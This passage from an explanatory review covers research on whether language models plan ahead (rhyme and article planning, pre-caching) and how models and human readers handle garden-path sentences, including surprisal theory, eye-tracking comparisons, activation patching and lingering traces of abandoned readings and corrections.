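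To tell them apart, they trained models without the terms where $j > i$. These "myopic" models could still read earlier states, but training never adjusted those states to help a later prediction. If ordinary models depend on pre-caching, myopic ones should do noticeably worse.

They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. The model reads random numbers and usually has to repeat the latest one, but with probability $p$ it must instead output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it is better to compute each one when its number arrives, even though the current output doesn't depend on it. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to do this, even at $p = 0.01$, where any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. The myopic models did little or no better than a model that always answers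 zero.

The result was different on ordinary text, where a small GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. However, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

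*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap. Its tiny models, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Part of the difference between the studies may come from their methods, because Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that turn earlier states into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well. Even so, Rofin and colleagues' myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as their normal ones, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching.

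Rofin and colleagues also describe a third route. A transformer uses the same learned numbers at every position, so a computation it learns because it is immediately useful at one position will also run at positions where it isn't.

Rofin and colleagues then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions were less useful than the others for guessing words up to five tokens ahead. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

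Measurements on average text are good evidence about that text, but they could miss rhyme planning because very few words in average text depend on a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared general text with rhyming couplets directly. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a future word from a model's internal state. In general text, probes for the eighth token ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme word was also about eight tokens away, probes at the line break did far better. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that how far ahead the information in a model's states extends depends on the task. The states mostly reflected the next few tokens in text generated from a simple grammar, but reflected tokens further ahead in path-finding.

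### The rhyme test on other models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method than a transcoder. They averaged a model's states over 85 lines with one rhyme and 85 with another, then added the difference to its state at a single token while it wrote. When they did this at the last word of the first line, nearly every model switched to the new rhyme almost as reliably as it normally rhymed. Words before the rhyme changed too. After *Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing*, one model's second line was *Soaring above where true joy will sing*. When steered towards rhymes with *light*, it wrote *Soaring above bathed in a golden light*.

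But the last word also determines the rhyme, so changing the model's state at that word may only change which sound it has to match. This doesn't show that the model has already chosen an ending. The line break is a better place to look for a choice, but the effect was clear there in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui confirmed this for Gemma 3 27B with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's states with those from another text. They took two first lines that differed only in their final word, such as *fright* and *fear*, and copied states from one to the other. The table shows the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the other first line's final word when they replaced a token's state at every layer.

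| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

In Gemma 3 27B, the state at the rhyme word controls the next line's ending up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, the state at the line break controls it, and five attention heads (the parallel lookups within a layer) do most of the copying from the rhyme word to the line break. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, but the contrast is too large for the small sample to matter much.

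The probes had also found the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models evidently store the information there without using it. This is a good reason to distrust any claim of planning based only on probes.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Anthropic experiment on four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and got a clearer negative result. In Gemma 2 2B, inserting a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases and left the rhyme unchanged. With *around* inserted, a typical result was *Around the beach he soon found out*.

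Jacopin found these features by a different method from Anthropic's, so they may have been the wrong ones. To avoid this problem, Jacopin replaced the model's whole state at the line break with its state from a poem identical except for the rhyme word. The new line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, which could easily be chance. But the original rhyme word was still in the text, and Ma and Rui's results suggest that small models get the rhyme from that word. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep a plan at the line break, but the rhyme could still influence the line before its last word.

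### How early the line bends towards the rhyme

The studies seem to disagree on that question. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they used steering to change the rhyme, the resulting lines led to the new rhyme no better than the old lines had. However, this test left the first line in place, so the model could look up a rhyme there whatever the second line said. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive to the wording.

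Both studies also found that the rhyme affects the model's output mostly near the end of the line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features that mark the approaching end of a line cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually affected the output only near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen sometimes found a feature for a specific word such as *night* just before the model wrote *in the night*. Most of these open models probably start a line without a planned ending and work toward one only in the last few words.

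Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to start earlier. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B does. None of these studies covers today's strongest models.

### One word ahead

The evidence is firmer over shorter distances. To continue *Someone who handles financial records is*, a model must choose between *a* and *an* before it writes *accountant*. Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose *a*, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was reliably right when the answer was *an*. Features for *accountant* were already active at the word *is*. Suppressing them made *an* less probable, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article.

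Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it continues text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the model tracks how many characters are left on the line and compares that number with the length of the word it is about to write. If the next word is *aluminum* and there isn't room, the model starts a new line first.

### When the next word is a surprise

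Looking ahead helps only if the model does it before writing the words that depend on it. Given *There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there*, Qwen-3 models below 14 billion parameters can work out that one dog remains, but they still produce phrases like *there are 1 dog*. By the time they write *1*, they have already written *are*.

A model that looks ahead can end up in the same situation, because it samples its words. Suppose it has prepared *accountant* and gives *an* a probability of 90%. One time in ten it will write something else, perhaps *a*. The state that favoured *accountant* is unchanged and now unhelpful. At the new position, the model has to find another ending, such as *bookkeeper*, but a suitable alternative won't always exist.

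When a model reads, someone else chooses the words, so the model can prepare only for continuations it has some reason to expect. In the sentence about the man and the deer, if the model's state at *deer* has prepared for a comma, that doesn't help it process *ran*.

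## Garden-path sentences in models and in human readers

Like a language model, a person who reads *While the man hunted the deer* and expects a comma next is unprepared for *ran*. Psychologists have studied how people read such sentences since the 1970s, and researchers now run the same sentences through language models. They can't compare processing times directly, because people slow down when they have difficulty, while a model sends every word through the same number of layers. Instead, they compare people's reading times with the model's surprisal, which only makes sense if higher surprisal should lead to longer reading times.

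### Three ways to mislead a reader

Much of the recent work uses sentences from Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. They wrote 24 sets like this one, in which *remained* is always the disambiguating word:

| Linguists' name | Misleading sentence | What prevents the first reading |
|---|---|---|
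| Main verb / reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | *who was* before *fed* |
| Direct object / sentential complement | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | *that* after *found* |
| Transitive / intransitive | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after *attacked* |

In the *fed* sentence, the girl seems to be feeding a lamb, but the sentence means that someone fed lamb to her. In the *found* sentence, she found out that the lamb remained calm. In the *attacked* sentence, as in the one about the deer, the lamb first looks like the victim but is the subject of a new clause.

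Adding the words or the comma in the last column gives a control sentence that has the same ending but doesn't mislead the reader. The garden-path effect is the extra time people take to read that ending in the misleading version. Since the ending has the same words in both versions, their length and rarity can't explain the difference.

### Two theories of the difficulty

According to the older theory, reanalysis, a reader builds one or a few analyses of a sentence and carries on until a word fits none of them. The reader then has to construct a new analysis, from memory or by looking back. This second stage takes time, and most sentences don't trigger it.

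Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, has no second stage. It assumes that readers spread their expectations over many analyses at once, and that each new word shifts the probabilities. Let $\mathcal{T}_t$ be the set of analyses compatible with the first $t$ words. Hale showed that the surprisal of word $t$ is

$$-\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_t} P(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_{t-1}} P(\tau)}$$

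The fraction is the share of probability that is left after the new word. If *remained* leaves a sixteenth of it, the surprisal is 4 bits, and each further halving adds one bit. According to the theory, reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, at the same rate in easy and hard sentences. Under this account, a garden path is just a place where a very improbable word appears.

Testing this requires probabilities for unlikely words. Researchers used to estimate these by asking people to guess the next word and counting the answers, but a few hundred guesses can't distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million. A language model assigns a probability to every word.

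### Eight milliseconds against three hundred

Huang and colleagues had 2,000 people read sentences hidden behind dashes on a screen. Each key press revealed the next word and covered the previous one, so the time between presses measured how long each word took to read. Each person read only four sentences of each kind, mixed in with ordinary ones, so they had little chance to get used to the structure. The delay was generally largest one word after *remained*. It averaged 202 milliseconds for the *fed* sentences, 150 for *attacked* and 64 for *found*.

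They then worked out from the ordinary sentences how much time each bit of surprisal costs, and applied that rate to the garden paths. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified version of the sum for the *fed* type. Over the disambiguating word and the two after it, GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the misleading sentence than in the control. In ordinary sentences, a bit costs readers about 2 milliseconds. The predicted delay is therefore

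$$4 \text{ bits} \times 2 \text{ ms per bit} = 8 \text{ ms}$$

and readers actually took more than 300 milliseconds longer over those three words.

The rounding hardly matters. A surprising word also slows the reader on the next few words, and including these delays in Huang and colleagues' figures gives about 3 milliseconds a bit, or 12 milliseconds in total. At the original rate, predicting 300 milliseconds would require the surprisal to rise by 150 bits, making the ending less probable by a factor of about $10^{45}$. Huang and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the logarithm of reading time, which is more favorable to the theory because it reduces the influence of very slow responses. The human effects were about half as large but still exceeded the predictions by factors of 3 to 27.

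GPT-2 also predicted roughly equal delays for the three types, although the *fed* sentences slowed people three times as much as the *found* ones. So multiplying all its predictions by a constant wouldn't make them match the human delays.

One of Huang and colleagues' comparisons supports the idea that reanalysis causes the part of the slowdown that surprisal doesn't predict. In *Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately*, the verb is wrong under any analysis. It slowed readers by only 57 milliseconds, much less than the two harder garden paths, which are grammatical. Reanalysis therefore seems to slow readers more than an error does. But surprisal also underpredicted the delay for these errors, by a factor of seven, so part of the shortfall must have another cause.

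The calculation is weaker evidence about how models recover than it may appear, because a model gives *remained* its probability before reading it. Any reanalysis at that word therefore comes too late to affect the surprisal. A surprisal that is low by human standards means that the model had given a verb some probability, but the model could still handle the rest of the sentence badly.

### Reading forward and looking back

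Many people look back when a sentence stops making sense, but readers in Huang and colleagues' experiment couldn't. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed the same sentences in full and recorded where people looked. They compared the eye movements of 368 readers with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from transformers, older recurrent networks and models with deliberately limited memory.

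Eyes move through a text in jumps, with pauses in between. Timkey and colleagues sorted first visits to a word by where the eyes went next. When the eyes moved right, the researchers recorded the time spent on the word, which they call forward reading time. They also counted how often the eyes jumped back to the left, which is called a regression. For regressions, they measured the time on the word before the jump and the regressive go-past time, which runs from first landing on the word until the eyes get past it, including all the rereading in between.

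As in the earlier experiment, the rates came from ordinary sentences. These are the average increases for the three garden-path types over their controls, with the model prediction that came closest:

| Measure | Readers, disambiguating word | Closest model | Readers, next word | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
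| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When people kept reading forward, surprisal from GPT-2 accounted for most of the delay, and the rest was within measurement uncertainty. The exception was the word after *remained* in the *fed* sentences, where the delay was three times the prediction. No model came close to predicting the delay when people looked back at earlier words. Even before their eyes moved back, they had spent an extra 51 milliseconds on the word they were reading, compared with a predicted 6.

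Timkey and colleagues tested whether surprisal theory could explain garden-path effects if very surprising words slow readers disproportionately. They compared the disambiguating words with words in ordinary sentences that were equally surprising according to GPT-2's probabilities. At 12 to 15 bits, the go-past time at the following word averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden paths. No function of surprisal alone can fit both averages, because it would predict the same reading time for the same surprisal.

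Stronger models are unlikely to help either. Within the families tested, models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects. A better predictor assigns higher probability to rare constructions, so its predictions match human readers less closely.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the difficulty of routine reading, and that a separate and much larger difficulty arises only when the reader fails to fit a word into the sentence. This is the best evidence so far for a second stage. Its weak point is how the cases were sorted. The forward cases are by definition those in which the reader didn't go back, so surprisal may do well there partly because the sorting removed the hardest cases. That still wouldn't explain the rereading, though. The eye movement itself doesn't account for all of the added difficulty either, because people slowed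 down a great deal even when dashes hid the earlier words and they couldn't reread anything. They presumably reworked the sentence from memory.

This matters in practice because some developers test an AI assistant's instructions on another AI system that plays the user. The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* gives the example of instructions for putting up a shelf that don't make clear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud. A simulated user that doesn't get confused where people do would miss the problem.

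### Whether models keep more readings open

Surprisal theory could still be right about people if their expectations differ from those of models. Perhaps a model keeps both readings of *The girl fed the lamb* available, while a person, with less room in memory, drops the unlikely one. The person would then be far more surprised by *remained* than the model's probabilities suggest, and the theory would have been tested with the wrong probabilities.

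Researchers can't set the number of readings in GPT-2, which has no explicit list of them. In the paper with the 8-millisecond sum, Timkey and colleagues therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the grammatical structure of a sentence together with its words. After each word, a search procedure keeps the $k$ most probable structures and discards the rest. The probability of the next word is an average over those it has kept:

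$$P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) \approx \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{top } k} P(w_{t+1} \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_t)\, P(s \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

with the weights $P(s \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$ rescaled to add up to one. Timkey and colleagues trained 20 of these parsers and ran them with twelve values of $k$ from 1 to 1,000.

Limiting the number of readings the parser kept made garden paths more surprising. The effect was largest when it kept between about 2 and 10 structures, few enough to lose the correct one before reaching *remained*. The effect was smallest when it kept only one, because it then analysed even the control sentences so badly that the disambiguating word was about equally surprising in both kinds of sentence. But when surprise was converted to reading times, the predicted delays were far shorter than the human ones at every setting.

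Timkey and colleagues also tested a parser that was as misled as possible. They kept 1,000 structures, removed by hand all those with the correct reading, and computed the surprisal from the rest. The predicted delays were still much too small.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the wrong reading has a probability of 95% and *remained* has a probability of 0.001 under it, while the correct reading has a probability of 5% and *remained* has a probability of 0.1 under it. The overall probability of *remained* is then about 0.006, a surprisal of 7.4 bits. Removing the correct reading lowers the probability to 0.001 and raises the surprisal to 10 bits. That increase of under 3 bits predicts only about 5 milliseconds of extra reading time. For a large effect, the probability of *remained* under the wrong reading would have to be practically zero, as grammar requires, but the parsers assigned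 it a much higher probability.

So the number of readings can't account for the gap, at least in this kind of parser. Timkey and colleagues take this as a reason to add a reanalysis stage. However, they diagnose the problem as the word not being surprising enough given the wrong reading, and better probabilities might fix that without such a stage.

### Training a model to be as surprised as people

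Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tried to build a model whose probabilities would correctly predict human reading times. They trained GPT-2 further on Huang and colleagues' garden-path sentences, with a loss that compared the reading times predicted from its surprisal with those of real readers. A penalty kept the predicted reading time per bit of surprisal close to its starting value. Without the penalty, the model reduced the loss by lowering its surprisal everywhere else, which increased the predicted reading time for each remaining bit.

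They tested each model on sentences it had not seen, with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point. The smallest GPT-2 did best. The table gives its predicted delay at the word after the disambiguating one, as a percentage of the human delay:

| Sentence type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| *fed* | 7 | 73 |
| *found* | 19 | 83 |
| *attacked* | 15 | 73 |

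The trained model also ranked the three types in the human order. Training on one type partly carried over to the others. A model trained only on *fed* sentences predicted a delay of 51.5 milliseconds for *found* sentences, up from 9.6. The new models also fitted people's reading times on ordinary stories better than before.

To check whether such training could make a model fit anything, Yoshida and colleagues used a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People read *attacked* more slowly in *The reporter that the senator attacked* than in *The reporter that attacked the senator*, although the verb is more predictable in the first. The best model reproduced only 22% of this slowdown, and the training usually made predictions for ordinary text worse.

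These results refute one argument against surprisal theory, that because existing models fail, every possible model must fail too. They don't establish that people reach their reading times this way. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers may train a model on reading times until it fits, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory. They suggest restricting the training, for instance to the amount and kind of text a person might read, or looking for evidence of the competing analyses in the brain.

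The trained model's probabilities are also probably no longer expectations about text. On one collection of stories, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing among) rose from 53 to 80, so it had become worse at predicting what people write. The original models learned their probabilities from how often words occur, which is why researchers used them as a stand-in for a reader's experience.

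Yoshida and colleagues fitted reading times from the key-press method, which combine all kinds of processing difficulty. But in the eye-tracking results, ordinary GPT-2 already predicts most of the 17-millisecond delay in forward reading. With the same number of milliseconds per bit, a model whose surprisal rises several times as much at the disambiguating word would predict a forward delay several times too long. To fit both groups of readers, the word's surprisal would have to be small for those who carry on and large for those who turn back.

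### A parser that starts again at every word

Hale is now among those looking for an alternative to surprisal. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) argue that surprisal mixes how much a word changes a reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure with how unexpected the word is for other reasons. *The dog chased the cat* and *The dog chased the table* have the same structure, so their last words change those beliefs by much the same amount, but *table* is far more surprising. For garden paths, they want to measure only the change in beliefs about structure.

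Their parser gives a probability to every possible structure of the whole sentence, first with *remained* and everything after it masked, then with *remained* revealed. If $q$ is the distribution before the word and $p$ the one after, the size of the change is

$$D_\alpha = \frac{\log \sum_{\tau} r(\tau)^{\alpha-1}\, p(\tau)}{\alpha-1}, \qquad r(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ runs over the structures and $r(\tau)$ is the factor by which the new word changed a structure's probability. The result is zero if the new word changes nothing. A structure that was almost ruled out and is now the favourite has a very large $r(\tau)$, and raising $\alpha$ makes such reversals count for more.

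The parser is built on RoBERTa, a BERT-family model in which every position can use information from every other. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave the same pretrained network a causal mask and trained it to predict the next word. Surprisal from this causal version predicted equal difficulty for the *fed* sentences, which are the hardest for people, and the *found* sentences, which are the easiest. A second causal version, which also predicted the grammatical role of the next word, ranked *found* as the easiest but did not distinguish the other two. Only the change in the masked parser's analysis ranked all three types in the order of difficulty for people, and higher values of $\alpha$ brought the effect sizes closer to those in people.

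It still fell short of the full human delay, and it was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a type are harder. The comparison also can't show that the causal mask causes the wrong order, because the masked and causal versions differ in what they learned to predict and in how Zhou and colleagues scored them.

In *The old man the boat*, *man* looks like a noun until the second *the* shows that it is a verb. Zhou and colleagues' parser recomputes its analysis of every word whenever a new one arrives, so it can relabel *man* immediately. They chose this design because a parser that fixes its scores for earlier words can't use later words as evidence against them. A causal model can't revise its state at *man*, and Ding finds that the abandoned reading still affects the model's later predictions.

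## What remains inside a model after a first reading is ruled out

Ding takes the design of the main experiment from *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006), in which van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues showed people a garden-path sentence and then asked them to finish another that began with words such as *While the nurse washed*. The misreading still influenced people's completions after they had given it up. They gave the verb an object, as in *While the nurse washed the baby*, in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the first sentence prevented the misreading.

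Ding looked for the same influence in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In models, researchers can also find out which words carry the influence by changing the words' states.

### Four sentences and a fragment

The model first reads one of these sentences:

| Sentence | Comma | Can the verb take an object? |
|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | no | yes |
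| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods | yes | yes |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods | no | no |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods | yes | no |

Only the top one is a garden path. The model then gets a new fragment that shares no content word with it, and Ding measures

$$L = \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

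Both strings have the same words and one comma. $L$ is high if the model treats the baby as what the nurse washed, and low if it treats the baby as the start of a new clause.

Comparing $L$ after the top two sentences wouldn't be enough, because a model that has just seen a writer leave out a comma may leave one out itself. Comparing *hunted* with *slept* has a similar problem, since the verbs differ in other ways. Ding therefore combines all four:

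$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

The two sentences in each bracket have the same punctuation, and both brackets compare the same two verbs, so an effect of the comma alone or the verb alone cancels out. The remaining effect, which Ding calls the residue, comes from having both a verb that can take an object and no comma after it. This combination produces the misreading.

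To put the residue in scale, Ding replaced the garden path with *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*, where the man does hunt the deer. The residue averaged 0.72 nats (units of natural logarithm), which roughly doubles the odds of an object and is 76% of the effect of this real object. It was positive in all 22 models given this test and distinguishable from zero in all but the tiny Pythia 160M.

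Ding held back 48 sets of sentences until the analysis was final. The effect was smaller on these, with a median of 0.36 nats, but again positive in every model. It also appeared in text that the models wrote. In 12 models, the garden path raised the share of completions with an object by an average of 5 percentage points, after the same corrections for the comma and verb.

### Commas and neighbouring words

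A model might have learned more specifically from the garden path that this writer omits commas after verbs that can take objects, and the formula doesn't cancel that out. Ding tested this possibility with *While the man hunted they ran into the woods*, which has the same verb and missing comma, but *they* can't be an object. After the correction for the verb, the garden path still raised later objects by 0.47 nats more than this sentence did. So about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could have been the object. Ding attributes the rest to the object the model predicts after *hunted*, before it has read any noun.

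Another possibility is that the model reacts to the words *hunted the deer* regardless of the grammar around them. *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods* contains the same three words, but the deer can't be the object of *hunted*. The effect of this sentence was typically only 12% of the residue, but it reached 45% in Llama 3.1 70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5 7B. In these models, a good part of the residue may not depend on misreading the whole clause.

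Sentences of the *found* type, such as *The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book*, left a residue of 0.03 nats. This is weak evidence either way, because even a real object in such a sentence changed the completions about the nurse by at most 0.20 nats.

### A trace that works the other way

Ding also measured the surprisal of *cried* in *While the nurse washed the baby cried*. If the residue were the only trace, this word should be more surprising after a garden path, because the model would be more inclined to read the baby as an object. On average, its surprisal barely changed, rising in some models and falling in others.

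The reason seems to be that two effects were working against each other. Psychologists have two main explanations for why people reuse sentence structures. One is that a structure stays active for a while after use, and the other is that people learn from their prediction errors, so a surprising structure changes their expectations more. Both explanations predict reuse of the same structure for most sentences, but they predict opposite results for a garden path, because the wrong structure was active and people learn the right one from the error.

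Ding found signs of both. In all 22 models, the residue was larger when the model had given a higher probability to an object after *hunted*. In 21 of them, the model was misled less at *cried* when it had given a lower probability to *ran*, an effect Ding calls adaptation.

Sentences with a surprising *ran* may also differ in other ways, so Ding kept the beginning up to *the deer* fixed and varied only what followed. More surprising continuations again produced more adaptation in the three models that had shown this effect in the earlier analysis, and made no difference in the other two.

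Adaptation also shows up in what models write. After a garden path, up to 29% of their completions were themselves garden paths without commas, compared with at most 2.4% after the version with a comma. This reverses the human result when all completions are counted. Llama 3.1 70B gave the verb an object 17.6 percentage points less often after a garden path. When Ding left out the completions that were garden paths, all 12 models gave the verb an object more often after a garden path, as people did. The people in the original study spoke their answers aloud and had no punctuation to imitate.

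### Swapping the states of "the deer"

Ding used activation patching to find out whether later text gets the object reading from the states of *the deer* or from the newer ones at *ran* and after it:

1. Run the version with a comma and save the states of *the deer*. Here the deer is already the subject of a new clause.
2. Run the garden path with the saved states in place of its own at every layer, and recompute *ran into the woods* from them. In this run, the model no longer reaches *ran* with the deer as an object.
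3. Let the fragment about the nurse attend to a mixture of the two runs. It gets the altered keys and values at *the deer* or at *ran into the woods*, and the original ones everywhere else.

The table gives the results for five of the nine models. The last two columns show how much the swap changed the garden-path effect on the surprisal of *cried*, in nats.

| Model | Residue left, *the deer* swapped | Residue left, *ran into the woods* swapped | Change at *cried*, *the deer* swapped | Change at *cried*, *ran into the woods* swapped |
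|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 83% | −0.51 | +1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28% | 103% | −0.83 | +1.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 96% | −1.11 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1% | 194% | −0.72 | +1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 189% | −0.79 | +1.46 |

In the two largest models, swapping the states of *the deer* removed almost all of the residue, though up to about a fifth could remain within the margin of error. Swapping the states of *ran into the woods* nearly doubled the residue, probably because those states carried the adaptation, which had been masking part of it. The last column supports this explanation, because *cried* became much more surprising without the original states at *ran into the woods*.

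On average across all nine models, 37% of the residue remained after the swap at *the deer*, and 101% remained after the swap at *ran into the woods*. Qwen3 8B kept 71% after the swap at *the deer*, so a large part of its residue must come from somewhere else.

To check that the swap didn't simply damage the sentence, Ding swapped in states of *the deer* from another run of the same garden path, after the irrelevant opening *It was a quiet morning*. This left 70% to 111% of the residue, so the swap's effect depends on which reading the new states contain. It also depends on which layers are changed. Changing only the upper half had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, where later text gets the old reading from the lower and middle layers.

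It apparently finds the grammatical role of *the deer* there. Ding trained a probe to tell objects from subjects in sentences without a comma, and the probe was right 96% to 99% of the time on sentences with a comma. But shifting the states along the direction the probe found removed more of the residue than random shifts did in only three of seven models, so the role probably doesn't lie along one simple direction.

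### Features for both readings

In an earlier study, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined how much of each reading a state contains before the disambiguating word arrives. They studied two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders, which break a state into recognizable features much as the transcoder did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

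One of Hanna and Mueller's examples is *After the politician signed the bill*. A comma would fit next if the politician signed the bill, and *was* would fit if "the bill" starts a new clause. Hanna and Mueller searched for the features that most affected the difference between the probabilities of the comma and *was*. In Pythia, the lower-layer features mostly detected single words such as *the*, while the upper layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

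More than half of the upper-layer features for each reading were active at once. When Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted the clause-ending features to match, the model's prediction switched to *was*. Doing the same to random features changed nothing. So the model's states contain some of the correct reading before the word that requires it appears.

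They then asked what happens to these features once the sentence is complete, and distinguished two possibilities. In repair, later positions select among the features for subjects and objects that the model has already computed. In reanalysis, which they define more narrowly than usual, later positions compute the structure again using only neutral information, such as which words occurred.

Hanna and Mueller checked whether Gemma reused its earlier features or formed new ones for grammatical structure when it answered yes-or-no questions about complete garden path sentences. They conclude that it did neither. The features behind its answers had almost no overlap with the earlier ones (0% for one sentence type and 0.2% for the other), and there were no new features for grammatical structure. The most influential features simply favoured *yes* or *no*, and some of them were typically active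 on words like *Certainly*.

This conclusion depends on how much of the mechanism they found. They measured that with a quantity called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{selected features}) - m(\text{no features})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no features})}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model favours one continuation over the other, and $F$ is averaged over the sentences. An $F$ of 1 means that the selected features reproduce the model's preference exactly. For Pythia, $F$ was 0.20 on sentences like *The guitarist knew the song* and 3.48 on sentences like *After the politician signed the bill*. In the first case, the selected features account for a fifth of the preference. In the second, they produce a preference more than three times too strong, which suggests that the selection left out many features that push the other way.

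For Gemma, the faithfulness values were only 0.07 and 0.23. Getting close to 1 would have taken more than a thousand features, too many to label by hand. Faithfulness this low weakens the finding of no repair. If the known features are only a small part of the mechanism, finding no overlap between two such small sets is poor evidence that the model reuses nothing. The low values don't undermine the finding that both readings are present, since a few features with a demonstrated effect are enough to show that.

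One of Hanna and Mueller's own results also suggests some reuse. When they removed ten features that favoured the misreading in sentences of the *fed* type, accuracy on questions about the *signed* type rose from 70.9% to 79.2%. Removing ten that favoured the correct reading lowered it to 60.4%. These changes amount to only four or five answers out of 48, and removing features found on the *signed* sentences themselves made little difference, so this is only weak evidence. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that they can't rule out a mechanism for reanalysis.

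### "Correction: The meeting is on Monday"

Ding also tested whether an explicit correction does better than a disambiguating word. Models read *The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.* and then continued *To confirm, the meeting is on*. The measure was

$$M = \log P(\textit{Thursday}) - \log P(\textit{Monday})$$

Any mention of Thursday might make the word more probable, so Ding subtracted the value of $M$ measured in a control whose opening sentence was *The dinner is on Thursday*. The 200 items came from ten templates on topics such as meeting days, cities and professions.

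In eight of nine models, the old value raised the log-odds of *Thursday* against *Monday* by between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2 to 10. *Monday* could still be far more probable than *Thursday*, but by a smaller margin than if nobody had ever said that the meeting was on Thursday. In the ninth model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the correction made *Thursday* less probable than in the control.

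To trace how the old value reaches the answer, Ding blocked attention between particular positions. In six models, the effect remained when the answer could not attend to the Thursday sentence, but disappeared when no later position could. In these models the route is indirect. The words of the correction attend to *Thursday*, their states pick up some information about it, and the answer then attends to those words.

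In Llama 3.1 70B, blocking the answer alone cut the pull to 48%, and blocking all later positions removed it. About half of the pull therefore seems to come directly from the original sentence, much as the residue comes from *the deer*. In two base models, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, blocking the answer alone removed or reversed the pull, which also suggests a direct route. But blocking all later positions, including the answer, left the pull in place or made it larger, which is hard to reconcile with a simple direct route.

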